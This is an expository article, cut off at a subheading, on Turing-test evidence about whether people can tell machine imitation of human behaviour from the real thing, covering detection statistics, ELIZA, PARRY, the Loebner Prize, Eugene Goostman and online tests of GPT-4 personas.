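# Turing-test evidence on whether people can tell imitated human behaviour from the real thing

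## The question and how an imitation game tests it

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with hidden correspondents and tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and most writing about it since has concerned intelligence. It also gives evidence about how closely a machine reproduces what people say, and whether an ordinary observer notices when it fails to.

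This question has become practical because of human models, which are learned systems that output what a person would say or do. A large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) becomes a human model when someone instructs it to reply as a nineteen-year-old student would. Researchers and companies can use human models where asking real people would be slow or expensive, for example to guess how users will react to a change or whether a person would approve of a plan. Some questions in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, depend on what happens when such a model gets people wrong. If readers can't see the errors, they won't know to check them, and the errors will affect decisions that rely on the model. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen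 (2026) describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing.

### Plausible, indistinguishable, accurate

Three properties of a model of human behaviour are easy to confuse. An output is *plausible* if some person might say it in that situation. A model is *indistinguishable* if it gives each reply as often as people do. A model is *accurate* if it outputs what a particular person would say in a particular situation.

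Suppose a ward manager texts a nurse called Maria to ask, "Could you take Saturday night?" A human model of Maria outputs "ok but you owe me one." Maria herself would have written "sorry, can't, it's my sister's wedding." A stranger would have no reason to suspect the model's reply, because nurses often send messages like it. But the reply is wrong about whether Maria would take the shift, which is all the manager cares about.

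A model can be indistinguishable from people as a group and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 60% of nurses refuse such a request and 40% accept. A model that refuses at random 60% of the time, in wording that nurses would use, is indistinguishable from nurses in general, but it matches a given nurse's answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always refuses would match 60% of the time, but it would be easier to detect, because anyone who watched it for a week would notice that it never accepted.

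Much also depends on whose behaviour the model has to match. A colleague who knew about the wedding would have spotted the false reply at once. Most Turing tests rely on strangers, and Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, discarded eleven games in which the interrogator knew the human witness personally. Such tests therefore bear on whether a machine resembles people in general, but give little evidence of whether it can predict a particular person.

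In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define a strict version of indistinguishability, which they call statistical imitation. It requires the imitator's outputs to stay within a small statistical distance of the target's for any mix of contexts. The researchers add that there is no good way to test this, since there may be infinitely many contexts. A Turing test makes the problem manageable by letting a questioner choose the contexts, but the verdict then holds only relative to that questioner.

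### Turing's game and its later forms

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, receives typewritten answers, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. On this wording, the standard for the machine is how often the man fools the interrogator. If men did so in 30 games out of 100, a machine would match them by doing the same.

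The wording leaves it unclear what the interrogator is looking for once the machine has joined. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) distinguishes a "gender test", in which the interrogator still tries to find the woman and doesn't know a machine is playing, from a "species test", in which the interrogator tries to find the human. Experimenters have mostly run the species test. The choice affects how hard it is for the machine to pass, because an interrogator who is attending to differences between women and men may miss the signs of a machine that an interrogator in the species test is looking for.

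In the species test, the *interrogator* asks the questions and gives the verdict, and a *witness* is a hidden human or machine who answers. Turing's 1950 version is a *three-party test*, in which the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and picks the human. Proudfoot (2024) recounts in *The Turing Test* that in 1952 Turing imagined a jury whose members each question a single witness. This is a *two-party test*, in which the interrogator says only whether the witness is human. The weakness Turing saw in it is that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

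In the three-party test, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so an interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time. A general tendency to believe or disbelieve people doesn't change that rate. The *win rate* is the share of games in which interrogators pick the machine as the human. *Interrogator accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts, which here equals 100% minus the win rate.

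In the two-party test, a guesser is also right half the time if half the witnesses are machines. But reports of these tests usually lead with the share of games in which interrogators judged the machine to be human, and guessing need not put that share at 50%, because it depends on how inclined interrogators are to answer "human". In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that interrogators judged the language model GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real people to be human in 67%. GPT-4 therefore fell short of the human baseline, although its result would look like a pass if compared with 50%. Without a human baseline, a two-party result is almost impossible to interpret. Jones and Bergen point out that the three-party test has a further advantage, because the interrogator compares the machine with an actual person and does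 not have to rely on a mental picture of how people behave.

In a later section of his paper, Turing wrote that he believed computers would play so well in about fifty years, or roughly by the year 2000, that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this forecast from the test itself and treats both the percentage and the duration as adjustable. Others have turned the forecast into a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later interpretations often count a machine as passing if no more than about 67% to 70% of human testers identify it, and Hayes and Ford misreported the figures as ten-minute conversations in which the machine must succeed 70% of the time. Proudfoot records that scholars still disagree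 about scoring, with some asking for a result better than chance and others for Turing's comparison with the man and the woman. The 70% figure is a poor threshold for judging whether errors are visible, because interrogators would still catch a machine that only just fulfilled the forecast in seven games out of ten.

### What a judge's accuracy implies about the transcripts

A little probability theory connects a judge's score to the difference between human and machine behaviour. ("Judge" here covers interrogators and also people or programs that only read finished text.) Suppose a fair coin decides whether the judge receives a transcript from a human or from a machine. Whatever the judge's method, it amounts to a set E of transcripts that draw the verdict "machine". Write H(E) for the probability that a human transcript falls in E, and M(E) for the probability that a machine transcript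 does. The judge is right when a machine transcript falls inside E or a human one falls outside it, so

probability of a correct verdict = ½ M(E) + ½ (1 − H(E)) = ½ + ½ (M(E) − H(E)).

The *total variation distance*, or TV, between the two distributions is the largest gap in probability that any such set can show, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible judge uses the set with the largest gap and is therefore right with probability

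(1 + TV) / 2.

This judge answers "machine" whenever the transcript is more likely to come from the machine than from a human. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that this rule is optimal. Following it requires knowing both distributions, which no real judge does. A real judge's accuracy *a* can be no higher than this judge's, so TV ≥ 2*a* − 1.

In the nurse example, if each transcript is reduced to "refuses" or "accepts", humans refuse 60% of the time and the crude model always refuses. The largest gap between their probabilities, TV, is therefore 0.4. The best judge is right 70% of the time, because calling every refusal "machine" and every acceptance "human" correctly identifies all of the machine's transcripts and 40% of the human ones. An actual judge with only a vague idea of how often nurses refuse might score 55%, which would show only that TV is at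 least 0.10, a quarter of its true value. A judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, which would establish nothing about TV.

So accuracy gives only a lower bound on the difference, and the true difference can be much larger. Imagine a machine whose every message contains an even number of characters. A human would produce twenty such messages in a row about once in a million tries, so after twenty messages TV is almost 1 and a program that counted characters would hardly ever err, but no interrogator would notice the pattern. Hayes and Ford give a more natural example from research by the sociolinguist Robin Lakoff, in which American women tended to use a wider range of colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would write "red". This difference helps an interrogator only if they have heard of it.

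TV measures how often two sources differ, not how much harm an error does. The even-numbered messages would harm no one. But a model that matched people perfectly except in one conversation in a thousand, where it approved a dangerous dose of a drug, would have a TV of about 0.001, and even the best judge would be right only 50.05% of the time.

Two refinements matter for interpreting experiments, and the first concerns the amount of text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the judge collects more independent samples from the same source. One reply from the crude nurse model allows at best 70% accuracy. Five replies to five such requests allow 96%, because five different nurses would all refuse only about 8% of the time. A model could therefore pass in a five-minute conversation and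 still be easy to detect over a month.

The other refinement concerns the three-party form, where the judge sees a pair. Research on detecting machine-written text often measures a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. For finished texts this is the three-party task. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a cap on it, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) writes out as

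AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The cap on accuracy is higher than (1 + TV)/2 when the judge compares two texts, because a pair can hold more information than a single text. Accuracy of 70% therefore guarantees a TV of at least 0.40 when the judge reads one text at a time, but only about 0.23 when the judge compares two. The 0.23 figure is a rough guide when the interrogator is live, because one witness's answers affect the questions put to the other.

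### Passing as a null result

A machine passes when interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a person. Hayes and Ford objected that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. Failure to find a difference has too many possible explanations. The machine's errors may be invisible to people, or the interrogators may have been bored, spent their five minutes talking about the weather, or not known which questions would reveal a difference.

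A *manipulation check* rules out some of these explanations. The experimenter includes a weak imitator that is plainly different from a person and sees whether interrogators notice. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In their 2026 experiments with five-minute games, interrogators correctly picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, which they could not have done if they had all been guessing. But the check only shows that interrogators can detect a large difference, and they may still miss smaller ones. Using imitators of graded quality would show more precisely how small a difference they can detect.

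A small experiment may also miss a difference, because with few games it is easy to get a result "not significantly different from 50%". A claim of passing therefore needs a confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. In one group of the 2026 experiments the machine won 49 games out of 108, or 45%. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so interrogators could be right as much as 64% of the time. The definition that Mitropolsky and colleagues use suggests a better claim, that the judge's success rate is at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. An experimenter can choose ε beforehand and check whether the whole interval for interrogator accuracy lies below ½ + ε. Estimating accuracy to within five percentage points either way takes about 385 games, and more if the same interrogators play repeatedly, since their verdicts are then not independent.

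Guessing can't explain a win rate well above 50%, because it would not favour the machine. But such a rate also means that the machine is not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Interrogators were right only 27% of the time against one model in 2026. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time, so the machine's transcripts must differ from the human ones. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues on similar grounds that the best a machine should achieve is 50%. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, and that one real witness might regularly beat another. That is true of particular pairs, but if both witnesses were people drawn at random, each would win half the time on average. A machine that wins 73% of its games therefore resembles an unusually convincing person more than a typical one.

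## Chatbots and contests before language models, 1966 to 2014

Between 1966 and 2014, several programs that understood almost nothing of what people typed to them passed for human with some judges. Their builders explained how the programs worked, so there is little doubt that they made large errors in imitating people. The early tests are therefore a good record of how people react to such errors. Judges often noticed something odd and found a human explanation for it.

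### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, the chatbot that Jones and Bergen later used as their weak imitator. The program held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words according to a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects back what the patient has said.

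ELIZA searched each message for keywords and used the one its script ranked as most important. Each keyword had a set of patterns, and each pattern had templates for a reply. One pattern matched any message containing "you", then some other words, then "me". If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program put "hate" into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" It also swapped pronouns, so that "my mother" became "your mother". It made these changes without any representation of what hatred or a mother is. It rotated the templates to avoid repeating itself, and if it found no keyword, it either returned to something the user had typed earlier or used a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

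Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question, so ELIZA's lack of knowledge looked like a therapist's technique.

Some users confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle describes the *ELIZA effect* as a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. It can occur even when users know they are talking to a program, as the secretary did.

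### PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built the program PARRY around a theory of paranoia to find out whether the theory produced the right behaviour. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) decided in advance to count the simulation as successful if psychiatrists conducting a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's. They believed that nobody had put a model of human mental processes through such a demanding test before.

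According to the theory, a paranoid person searches what others say for signs of hostility. So PARRY used word patterns to classify each message from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It treated "You are mentally ill" and questions about the patient's sex life as insults, and mentions of electric shock as threats. The program kept three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raised anger, threats raised fear, and mistrust rose with both, while benevolent and neutral messages lowered all three. These numbers and the topics discussed so far determined which list of prewritten sentences the reply came from. If PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one. PARRY had a strong version with delusions about the Mafia and a weak version that was only suspicious.

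#### Rating the paranoia

Colby's group called their experiments "Turing-like" because none of them followed Turing's rules. In the earliest, reported in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971), the judges weren't looking for a machine. The experiment adapted a proposal by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who thought judges should look for some ordinary human characteristic and not know that a computer was involved. Such a test can show the direction of an error. If judges trying to tell men from women find a simulated man easier to identify as male than a real one, the simulation is "too male".

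Eight psychiatrists each interviewed two "patients" by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. One was a patient from a locked hospital ward and the other was a version of PARRY. The psychiatrists rated the paranoia in each reply from 0 to 9 and kept a running overall rating. The researchers then mailed transcripts to 105 randomly chosen psychiatrists, of whom 33 returned usable ratings. Of all 41 judges, 15 gave PARRY the higher final paranoia rating, 20 gave the patient the higher one and 6 rated them equally.

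The split of 15 to 20 combines results for two versions of PARRY that erred in opposite directions. Leaving out ties, judges rated the strong version more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 comparisons, and the weak version in only 4 of 22. Colby and colleagues considered the total close enough to even to support the claim of a good simulation, but the experiment did not show that either version matched the patients' level of paranoia. It did show that the builders could turn PARRY's paranoia up or down, which was one of its aims.

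#### Asking which one is the machine

Colby and his colleague Franklin Hilf then used the interviews to test whether judges could tell which patient was the computer. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports the results. They sent 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists a pair of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, both by the same interviewer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Since psychiatrists might know patients but not programs, the researchers also wrote to 100 members of a professional computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

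In one experiment, 33 readers rated paranoia, and in another, computer scientists scored 48%. A common retelling merges the two into a claim that 33 psychiatrists scored 48%.

Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 67%, and even this is probably too narrow, because all the readers judged transcripts from the same eight interviewers and the human answers came from only four patients. PARRY also had help from one of the researchers, who corrected the psychiatrists' misspellings during the program's interviews before it received them.

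A greater weakness is that nobody had questioned PARRY in order to expose it. The researchers had not told the interviewers about the simulation, because they had found that people who know about a program ask questions designed to detect it. That made sense for a study of paranoia, but it meant that the readers saw only replies to questions a doctor would ask a patient, such as what had brought him to the hospital. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews themselves.

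#### The random version

A follow-up experiment casts more doubt on the result than any of these limitations. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a version of PARRY that replied with its prewritten sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and mailed them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly identified the machine.

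The random version tested whether readers could detect a poor imitation, and they couldn't. If readers can't detect a program that ignores every question, their failure to detect PARRY isn't evidence that PARRY's errors were small.

Yet readers could see that something was wrong. In the same mailing, they rated the random version's replies 5.94 out of 9 for thought disorder, against 2.99 for the patients' replies. About half the readers still decided that the patient's interview was the one with the computer. A judge can identify a machine from an error only by noticing the error and thinking it more likely to come from a machine than from a person. Psychiatrists who expected disordered thinking had good reason not to see it as a sign of a machine.

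Colby and Hilf also asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate pairs of interviews, with each judge scoring four of twelve characteristics. The ordinary version of PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven. It scored higher for thought disorder (3.78 against 2.29) and suspiciousness (4.33 against 2.87), while the patients scored about twice as high for delusions (3.06 against 1.51). The ratings thus identified several differences between PARRY and the patients, even though psychiatrists could not pick out the machine. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges which one is the machine is too coarse a test to guide improvements.

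#### How the character excused the errors

The obvious objection to PARRY is that a paranoid patient can say something irrelevant without arousing suspicion. Weizenbaum made the point satirically in 1974 by proposing a simulation of infantile autism that never replied.

The interviewers' comments from 1971 support the objection. When one psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?", PARRY replied, "Shouldn't I be?", and the psychiatrist commented only that the question hadn't worked too well. A little later the psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist recognised this as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Among the dozens of clinicians who tried early versions informally, three diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues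 attributed this to PARRY's poor grasp of language, which produced irrelevant replies that looked like inattention.

Colby answered his critics in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974). One criticism was that any list of paranoid-sounding sentences would have done as well. Colby replied that the rules for choosing among them mattered, since the random version had received much worse ratings for thought disorder. This is a fair defence of the rules, but it relies on the ratings, because readers asked to identify the machine had done no better with the random version than with PARRY. Another criticism was that PARRY was an illusion. Colby replied that it did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

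He also agreed that picking out the machine was not a stringent test, since over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human." He preferred to measure how far the model still fell short of patients. On a scale of linguistic comprehension, patients scored 7.42, the previous version of PARRY scored 5.25 and a newer version scored 5.48. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap.

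### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize let members of the public question the programs themselves, whereas PARRY's expert judges had read finished interviews. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched the prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, and the first contest took place in 1991. In the early years, each program or hidden person conversed on a single topic chosen in advance. Judges ranked all of them from least to most human and marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began. The highest-ranked program won $2,000, even if no judge had taken any program for a person.

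The 1991 winner was PC Therapist, by the programmer Joseph Weintraub, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. This suited a program that often failed to follow what people typed, because a judge expecting whimsy may take an irrelevant reply as a joke.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993). Turing's test is demanding because the interrogator may ask about anything, so a program can't prepare for every question. The contest removed this difficulty by limiting the topic. It also told judges to converse naturally and avoid trickery, which ruled out many questions that would have exposed a program. Shieber also argued that the goal was too distant for a prize to help. He compared the contest to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which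 would have rewarded people for jumping a little higher without teaching them anything about flying.

Loebner replied that his contest was the first formal attempt at a Turing test, and that this alone justified it. That is a reasonable defence of holding the contest, but it doesn't address what a judge's mistake proves when the rules discourage searching questions. The organisers dropped the restriction on topics from 1995.

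Programs did less well after that, although short conversations still helped them. In the 2008 final, judges had five minutes to talk to a program and a person side by side. The winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges, and two other programs fooled one each. From 2010, judges had 25 minutes. Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person, but nobody ever won it.

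In 2007 Loebner screened the entries with very simple questions about what a hammer is for, whether a train or a plane is faster, and what had come up earlier in the conversation. Matching keywords helps little with such questions unless the programmer has anticipated them. A program that only matches keywords has to change the subject or make a joke when they haven't, and whether that exposes it depends on whether the judge insists on an answer.

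### When judges take people for machines

Judges in the contests also mistook humans for computers. At the 1991 contest, three judges classified Cynthia Clay, a hidden human whose topic was Shakespeare, as a computer. One of them thought no person would know so much about the plays. At the 2003 contest, at the University of Surrey, the two hidden humans, a man and a woman, each received a rating of "definitely a machine" from two judges. One judge gave that rating to both.

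Researchers call this the *confederate effect*, because the people recruited to sit among the machines are known as confederates. Misclassifying people lowers a judge's accuracy even if the machine has not improved. Suppose half the witnesses in a two-party test are machines, and two judges each correctly identify 80% of them. If the first judge also mistakes 10% of the humans for machines, that judge's overall accuracy is 85%. If the second mistakes 40% of the humans for machines, accuracy is only 70%. The machine is equally good in both cases, but the second judge has a poorer idea of what people are like.

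The Shakespeare judge underestimated how much a person might know. Colby's group had noticed a similar problem with how people behave. In their informal experiments, ordinary judges could not tell a program with limited language from a person who joked around or ignored the conventions of an interview. A hidden human who behaves unusually therefore makes the program harder to identify. This is one reason to report how often judges correctly identify the people as well as the machines.

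### Eugene Goostman

Before language models, the most widely reported claim of a Turing-test pass was for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Veselov explained that a boy of that age knows some things but can't be expected to know everything. Judges could also excuse grammatical mistakes because English was supposedly the boy's second language.

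Goostman convinced 29% of judges that it was human in five-minute conversations at a contest at Bletchley Park, England, in June 2012. The contest had 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five chatbots. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, it convinced ten of 30 judges (33%). Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the 2014 event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He treated Turing's 1950 forecast as a 30% pass mark. Warwick acknowledged earlier claims of a pass, but argued that this event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, that its results were independently verified, and that nobody had set the topics or questions in advance.

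Critics replied that other programs had already passed by the same standard. PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991. In 2011 a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had received 59.3% of 1,334 votes at the Techniche festival, though most came from the audience. Warwick's point about unrestricted topics answers the comparison with PC Therapist well, but it applies less clearly to Cleverbot.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to how Goostman had won its votes. He thought an untrained judge might mistake its evasions for wit, but that anyone who knew how such programs work would soon find the constant misdirection obvious and irritating.

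The sample was also small. Ten judges out of thirty is compatible with an underlying rate of about 19% to 51%, and if two of the ten had decided differently, the result would have been 27%, below Warwick's threshold. Each judge talked to a real person and the chatbot at the same time, so guessing would be expected to produce a rate of 50%. The lower rate of 33% suggests that many judges could see a difference.

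The boy's age and nationality still helped, because they changed the kind of person judges compared the chatbot with. Suppose a chatbot gives irrelevant replies to 60% of questions, and a judge thinks an adult native speaker would do so 2% of the time. One irrelevant reply is then 30 times as likely from the chatbot as from a person, and a judge who started with even odds should be 97% sure of talking to a machine. If the judge instead expects a foreign child, who might misunderstand 20% of questions, the same reply is only three times as likely from the chatbot, and the judge should be 75% sure.

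But a character excuses only the errors that such a person might make, and a judge can ask about things the person would know. In June 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. He asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered "Something between 2 and 4" and suggested three. It gave the same answer for an ant. A 13-year-old still learning English might well not know how many legs an ant has, but he would know that a mountain is bigger than a shoebox.

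## Two-party tests with language models, 2023 and 2024

Eugene Goostman's 33% came from only 30 judges. Once language models could hold a fluent conversation, researchers began running Turing tests online, where they could collect thousands or millions of verdicts. The first large measurements came from two-party tests in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since moved to three-party tests, but people still quote the earlier figures, which are easy to misread.

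### "Human or Not?"

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models, ran the largest of these tests as an online game. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played in the first month and made more than 10 million guesses. Each player chatted anonymously with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. The two took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds to write each one, and the chat ended after two minutes. In most chats, each side sent four or five messages. When two people were paired, each was both interrogator and witness.

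The bots were language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each had a *persona prompt*, a set of instructions giving it a character and style. One bot was Henry, a 41-year-old vet in Honolulu who was bad at maths and rudely told anyone with a factual question to use Google. His prompt included that day's local weather and headlines in case a player asked. Another was Moses, who wanted the player to join him in travelling to the promised land. Some bots spelled perfectly, while others made mistakes and used slang. The developers delayed the replies to imitate typing and programmed some bots to leave if a player was offensive. They varied the characters partly so that no single habit would give all the bots away.

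Many players took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person. The developers had anticipated this, and in 26,000 conversations that contained a comment about spelling, players recognised the bots only 54.7% of the time. Questions about relationships, opinions and religion made almost no difference, because the bots could draw on invented life stories. Other players exploited the way language models work. A bot whose character spoke only English might claim not to know another language but respond correctly to a message in it. Asking for a word spelled backwards could also expose a bot, since language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters.

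Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, including 60% of those with a bot and 73% of those with a human. Jannai and colleagues compared the 68% with Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, while noting that he had assumed five minutes of questioning. But the overall figure depends on the share of partners that were bots. That share must have been about four in ten to produce 68%, and an even split would have given 66.5%.

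Players judged their partner to be human in 40% of games with bots and 73% of games with people, so two minutes were enough for many players to notice a difference. On an even split of bots and people, these rates give an accuracy of 66.5%. By the earlier inequality (TV ≥ 2*a* − 1), the total variation distance between the bots' chats and people's chats was therefore at least 0.33.

Chance hardly affects these numbers because there were so many guesses, but the choice of players and the format do. The players had selected themselves, could play as often as they liked, and were often there for fun. Some pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. Partners still correctly identified 75.3% of the people who used such phrases as human. But because some people were pretending, players often decided that a bot's nonsensical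 message came from a person pretending to be a bot.

The short chats probably made the bots harder to detect. A player with four or five short messages has little chance to follow up an evasive answer, so the 60% reflects something close to a first impression. On the other hand, everyone in the game was looking for bots, and people who don't expect bots would probably detect them less often.

### Leaning towards one answer

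Players who were very polite apparently leaned towards answering "human" whoever they were talking to, a tendency psychologists call *response bias*. They correctly identified human partners 80.9% of the time, above the average of 73%, but identified bots only 52.2% of the time.

Two numbers are needed to separate response bias from a real ability to tell machines from people. The *hit rate* is the share of machines that an interrogator calls machines. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people that the interrogator calls machines. Suppose three interrogators each question 100 machines and 100 people:

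| Interrogator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Machines judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anna is more suspicious than Ben, but they are equally good at telling machines from people. Each is 20 percentage points more likely to say "machine" about a machine than about a person. Carla can't tell the difference. But if a report gave only the last column, Anna would look better than Ben, and Ben no better than Carla.

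Jones and Bergen used a standard measure of discrimination called d′ (pronounced "d prime") in one of their analyses:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate).

Z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. In the model behind the formula, each witness makes a more or less machine-like impression, and the interrogator says "machine" when that impression passes a threshold. If the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, d′ is the distance between the average machine and the average person, in standard deviations. A more suspicious interrogator has a lower threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. Anna and Ben both have a d′ of 0.52, and Carla has a d′ of 0.

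The same calculation for some of the groups that Jannai and colleagues describe shows which players were leaning and which had a real advantage:

| Games in "Human or Not?" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.0% | 27.0% | 33.0 | 0.87 |
| Player was very polite | 52.2% | 19.1% | 33.1 | 0.93 |
| Player discussed social media trends | 55.4% | 20.3% | 35.1 | 0.97 |
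| Player was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 23.8% | 39.8 | 1.06 |
| Player asked for things AI usually refuses | 64.9% | 25.2% | 39.7 | 1.05 |

Polite players were barely better than average at telling bots from people. Players who talked about social media trends had similar results, because almost any reply on the subject seemed human. Players who were rude, or who asked for things that AI systems usually refuse, were better at identifying both bots and people. Their messages may have provoked replies that differed more between the two. But players chose their own approach, so the ones who chose these approaches may also have been better at the game already.

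### The public test of GPT-4

Jones and Bergen criticised "Human or Not?" because its short turns ruled out complex questions and players had to spend some of their time proving that they were human. They also objected that it had no weak imitator to show whether players were paying attention. In 2023 they ran their own test on a public website, with separate interrogators and witnesses, a five-minute limit and ELIZA as a manipulation check. They analysed 4,730 games, including 793 with human witnesses.

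The machine witnesses were 45 combinations of a language model, a prompt and a temperature, which is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The site's software favoured witnesses that had done well so far, so the better ones played more games. The researchers gave the prompts code names. These are some of the results:

| Witness | Judged human | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 793 |
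| GPT-4, "Dragon" prompt | 49.7% | 855 |
| GPT-4, "Sierra" prompt | 39% | 90 |
| GPT-4, "November" prompt | 31% | 446 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 171 |
| GPT-4, a prompt from "Human or Not?" | 21% | 43 |
| GPT-3.5, "November" prompt | 20% | 79 |
| GPT-4, "India" prompt | 6% | 18 |

Dragon described a young, sassy person who typed mostly in lower case, made spelling mistakes, knew little, was bad at maths and didn't intend to try very hard to convince anyone. Like Goostman's age and nationality, these traits gave the machine an excuse for short or unhelpful answers. They also hid some of a language model's strengths, since a witness who knows everything also arouses suspicion.

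GPT-4's score varied too much between prompts to be quoted without naming the prompt. The Dragon prompt was a slightly edited version of Sierra with a less informal character. Lowering Dragon's temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduced its score from 50% to 30%, and asking for fewer mistakes reduced it to 35%. Similar edits to other prompts didn't have the same effects, and the researchers often could not tell what made a prompt work. A poor score may therefore reflect a poor prompt, and the researchers thought it likely that better prompts than Dragon existed.

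Players of "Human or Not?" took its bots for human 40% of the time, but a prompt from that game, included in the table, scored only 21% here. The 21% comes from a small sample and covers only one of the game's many characters. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a score from one test will hold in another with different players and more time.

ELIZA passed as human more often than every version of GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. It didn't give the long, helpful answers people expected from AI, and some interrogators thought it was too poor to be a current system. Even so, interrogators identified it as a machine far more often than Dragon, so they were not all guessing.

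Interrogators were doing more than guessing about Dragon, even though its score was 49.7%. They called Dragon a machine in 50.3% of its games but called human witnesses machines in only 34% of theirs. This record is much closer to Ben's in the example than to Carla's. Participants tended to answer "AI", perhaps because they assumed that few people were online. This tendency lowered the scores of both machines and people.

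Interrogators became more accurate as they played more games, and first-time interrogators played 709 of Dragon's 855 games but only 308 of the 793 human games. A fairer comparison uses only first games, in which interrogators judged Dragon to be human 51% of the time and people 63% of the time. This reduces the gap from 16 points to 12, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19.

#### What interrogators noticed

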